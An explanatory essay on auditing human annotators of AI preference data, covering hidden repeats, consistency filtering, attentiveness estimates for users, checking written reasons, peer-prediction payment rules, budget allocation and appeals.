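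Anthropic then considered judging people by how well they reviewed others, but this didn't match the researchers' own view of who wrote good conversations. The researchers ended up reading samples of the conversations themselves, concentrating on the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, and looked for sophisticated and varied writing. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge responses well, but the preference for dead links suggests that this was only partly true.

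Unlike comparisons among peers, expert re-review can catch mistakes that most annotators make. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls it the industry's main method of quality control, but argues that it can require too many samples when the task is to choose between responses. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer response A to response B. A careful annotator and a careful expert, each choosing independently, will agree only 58% of the time, while someone guessing will agree with the expert 50% of the time. Distinguishing the careful annotator from the guesser with reasonable confidence would take about 150 reviewed items.

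A dataset can also look worse than it is when individual annotators often disagree with experts. On about 320 pairs, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' choices. Part of the crowdworkers' disagreement was probably random error that averaged out in training. Removing everyone who often disagreed with the researchers would have discarded useful data.

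### Hidden repeats

Hidden repeats show annotators the same pair again without telling them. This compares annotators with themselves, so it doesn't penalize anyone for an unusual taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* recommends this kind of check over expert review for preference data. An annotator with a stable preference might give the same answer 90% of the time when they see a pair again, while a guesser would do so 50% of the time. A handful of repeats could begin to separate the two.

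Many people's answers aren't that stable, however. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They also compared each person's harm ratings for three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

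Ghafouri and colleagues think that when people answer identical items inconsistently, it is mostly because they have no real opinion. If so, an annotator can answer a trivial item inconsistently and still judge serious ones carefully. The items repeated to check consistency should therefore include the kinds that matter for training.

One proposal is to repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and to collect at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In the example given, five annotators rate 2,000 items each, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Collecting enough repeats would be much harder in a project with many annotators who each do a little. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, so a 5–8% rate would give three to five repeats. Collecting 15 would take more than a fifth of that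 person's work.

Annotators can pass a consistency check by following a fixed rule. Someone who always picks the longer response will be perfectly consistent, as will someone who always picks the first response shown, if the order stays the same. Swapping the order exposes the annotator who picks by position but not the one who picks by length.

### Does filtering remove noise or people?

When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the more inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts are better if those annotators were answering at random, but if they had a different view of harm, the filter excluded their judgments because of it.

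The filter may have removed more than noise. It split annotators at the median and treated half of them as unreliable, which is a large share. The scores formed a continuous range with no separate group of bad annotators, so any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary.

The paper's appendix also compares verdicts when the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at a time. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. It's unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. But dropping half of the annotators for any reason would change some verdicts, and the difference between 17 and 11 is not large.

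The filter's measure of inconsistency is also open to question, because it did not use repeated items. The researchers grouped different prompts by theme, such as privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied overall. Suppose one annotator rates five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some are much worse than others, and another rates all five 80. The first will tend to look inconsistent, though that annotator may have read more carefully.

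The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts an average of about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased toward permissiveness. But ratings near the top of a scale have less room to vary, so people who consider a whole theme very harmful may look consistent partly for that reason. Either way, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.5 points and give the developer a stricter definition of harm.

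Among 97 annotators, demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. Filtering out inconsistent annotators therefore probably wouldn't remove one demographic group in particular, although it could still remove a point of view.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. A developer could find out by training one model with the inconsistent annotators' feedback and one without it, then comparing both with judgments from new people. It could also give some real repeats to the annotators it planned to remove. Feedback from those who answered consistently would be hard to dismiss as noise.

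### Checking users who volunteer feedback

Chatbot users who choose between two responses are even harder to audit. Developers don't control what users ask, so they can't easily give them gold items or repeats. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two responses with models of different quality. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's response more often, while careless users should choose each about equally often.

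They assume that

$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If $\mu$ is 74%, a fully attentive user should pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, a half-attentive one 31 times, and a random clicker 25 times.

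In simulations with 400 users, dropping the 20% who seemed least attentive raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both responses in a comparison came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because attentive and careless users looked the same.

The simulated users either followed a reward model's scores or chose at random. Real users might choose a weaker model's response because it is shorter or friendlier. The method would treat them as careless, and removing their choices would make the stronger model seem more popular than it is. Cai and Li suggest grouping users who ask about different subjects, but this would not fully solve the problem, since two people with the same question can want different answers.

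### Inspecting written reasons

A preference label contains little information, so a project may learn more about an annotator by asking for an explanation. In Community Alignment's training phase, annotators had to explain every choice. Auditors from Meta and the company that supplied the annotators rated a random sample of the explanations as high, medium or low quality. A group could continue only if at least 85% of its explanations were rated medium or high. In the main phase, the project asked for explanations on 28% of annotations and removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor ones, pasted the same text or appeared to be using AI.

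Tamber and colleagues used an AI judge to check every explanation in PrivacyAlign, their dataset about leaks of private information. The judge scored how specific each explanation was and flagged the weak ones. The researchers then reviewed annotators with many flags and, if they agreed that the work was poor, removed all of that person's annotations. They also dropped clearly rushed work.

Reading annotators' explanations can reveal misunderstandings that scores don't show. If annotators are asked to judge privacy and one writes that a message was bad because it was too short, project staff can see the mistake and explain the task again. But people can't always tell what influenced them, so a sensible explanation may not be the real reason for a choice. Chatbots are also good at writing specific explanations, so an AI judge that rewards specificity may pass an annotator who pastes in chatbot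 text and flag a careful one who writes "B gives away her diagnosis."

The language required for explanations can limit who takes part. Community Alignment required annotators to write them in English, even when they judged responses in Hindi or Portuguese, so that the supplier could check them. The researchers acknowledge that their data may not represent people in places where English isn't spoken.

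*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected safety ratings of AI-generated images, used software to flag raters who failed attention checks, finished in under 20 minutes, left fewer than two comments or rated inconsistently. A person then examined each flagged rater's work. One suspicious pattern was a series of ratings that took less than 10 to 15 seconds each, with occasional long pauses. A rater who is just fast or quiet could show any one of these signs, so it makes sense to use them only to decide whose work to read.

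### Paying for informative answers

The checks so far try to catch poor work after it happens. Peer prediction instead uses payment rules meant to make honest effort the most profitable strategy, even when no one knows the right answers. In Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh's 2013 version, an annotator earns more for agreeing with a colleague on the same item, but loses money if their answers to unrelated items also match.

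Suppose annotators mark responses as harmful or harmless. A fifth of the responses are harmful, and careful annotators are right 90% of the time. Two careful people will agree on 82% of items. Each calls 26% of responses harmful, so their answers to two different items will match 62% of the time by chance. If full agreement is worth $1, the rule pays the difference, or 20 cents per item:

| What the two annotators do | Match on the same item | Match on different items | Payment |
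|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge carefully | 82% | 62% | 20 cents |
| One judges carefully, the other always says "harmless" | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Both always say "harmless" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both copy the same chatbot, which calls 26% harmful | 100% | 62% | 38 cents |

If the project paid annotators for raw agreement, two people who always said "harmless" would earn more than two careful ones. Subtracting the agreement expected by chance removes that incentive, because annotators who ignore the item earn nothing.

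But the last row shows a serious weakness in peer prediction, which rewards information about the item whether or not it concerns quality. The chatbot's verdicts depend on the item, so two people who copy them agree far more than chance would predict and earn nearly twice as much as careful judges. The same would happen if annotators all chose the longer response.

It also pays people with unusual tastes less, even when they are honest. A method that the MIT researcher Drazen Prelec published in 2004 tries to address this by also asking people to predict others' answers. It rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, so people with a minority opinion can still earn well. Annotators may find such rules hard to understand, and a payment rule can change their behavior only if they understand it or trust advice to answer honestly. For preference data, combining a decent hourly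 wage with gold items that test for the easy cues seems safer.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Every dollar spent on checking annotators is a dollar not spent on new labels. The figures here are only illustrative. Suppose a project with the same 1,000 annotators has $100,000, pays $1 for an ordinary judgment and $10 for an expert's:

| Purpose | Cost | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| New items | $70,000 | One judgment on each of 70,000 pairs |
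| Overlap | $10,000 | Two more judgments on 5,000 of those pairs |
| Gold items | $10,000 | Ten per annotator |
| Expert review | $10,000 | 1,000 judgments |

The gold items let the project remove most of the guessers. With a pass mark of 7, this would raise average label accuracy from 88% to 89.6%, a small gain for a tenth of the budget, particularly since training can average out much random error. If 30% of annotators were guessing, the same test would raise accuracy from 78% to 87%. The project could run a small pilot to estimate the share of guessers before it commits the money.

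Guessers may also produce more than their share of the labels. If each of the 50 guessers produced five times as many labels as a careful person, they would supply 21% of the data. At Anthropic, workers paid by the task made up about half of the regular group but produced 80–85% of its comparisons, partly because they took on more work. Such uneven output is a good reason to test people in proportion to how much they produce, though it doesn't mean the most productive workers are careless.

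Expert reviews are too expensive for judging every annotator individually, since 1,000 reviews would cover only one label from each. They are better for estimating the dataset's overall error rate, which 500 reviews of randomly chosen labels would do to within about 3 percentage points. The project could use about 270 more to check five ordinary labels from each of the roughly 54 people who failed the gold items. The remaining 230 could go to pairs on which the overlapping annotators disagreed. Using all 1,000 on disputed pairs would miss the mistakes on which everyone agreed.

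A project studying disagreement should spend more of its budget on overlap, and one where drift is a concern should set aside some for anchor items. With only 100 annotators, ten gold items each would cost $1,000 instead of $10,000. The project could then afford 20 or 30 each, which would be wise because each annotator would supply ten times as much of the data.

### Who audits the auditors

Reviewers can be careless too, and a high approval rate like that of Slashdot's metamoderators doesn't rule this out. A project can test its reviewers with labels it knows are wrong, and can hide the original label until the reviewer has chosen one.

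An audit should also check work that was not flagged for review. In PrivacyAlign, people reviewed annotators whom the AI judge had flagged often. This protected careful annotators from false accusations, but it could not reveal poor annotators whom the judge had missed. The reviewers could have estimated how many there were by reading a random sample of unflagged explanations.

Auditors may also have an interest in the result. The supplier's managers helped rate the explanations in Community Alignment, and a group of the supplier's annotators could not start the main work until enough of its explanations passed. Involving Meta's own auditors was a sensible protection. A project could go further by having both sets of auditors independently rate some of the same explanations.

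Appeals protect annotators from mistakes and help the project find bad test items. An annotator who fails should be able to see the item, explain their answer and have someone new decide. If the item was wrong, the project should discard it and recalculate everyone's score, since most people who failed because of it won't complain. In the example with 1,000 annotators, about 54 people fail. If all of them appealed and each case took 15 minutes, reviewing the appeals would take less than two days.

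Paid annotators have more at stake in an audit than Stack Exchange's volunteers, because they can lose wages or access to future work if they fail. *POQue* (2022), a dataset about events in stories, excluded the work of 26 people, judging that ten had acted in bad faith and that 16 had tried but kept misunderstanding the instructions despite repeated feedback. It paid everyone who had tried. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) followed the rules of the recruitment platform Prolific and withheld payment only from annotators who failed two attention checks in one survey or a comprehension check at the very beginning. A comprehension check is fairer at the start than at the end, because people who fail it have lost only a few minutes.

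Checks on speed and copying can also flag honest annotators, such as someone who copies a phrase to look it up in a dictionary. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with Community Alignment's software that some needed help by video call, and a strict time limit could have excluded them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend setting realistic time expectations and letting annotators answer "unsure" without a penalty. If annotators lose money whenever they admit doubt, even careful ones will learn to guess, which produces the kind of label the project was trying to remove.
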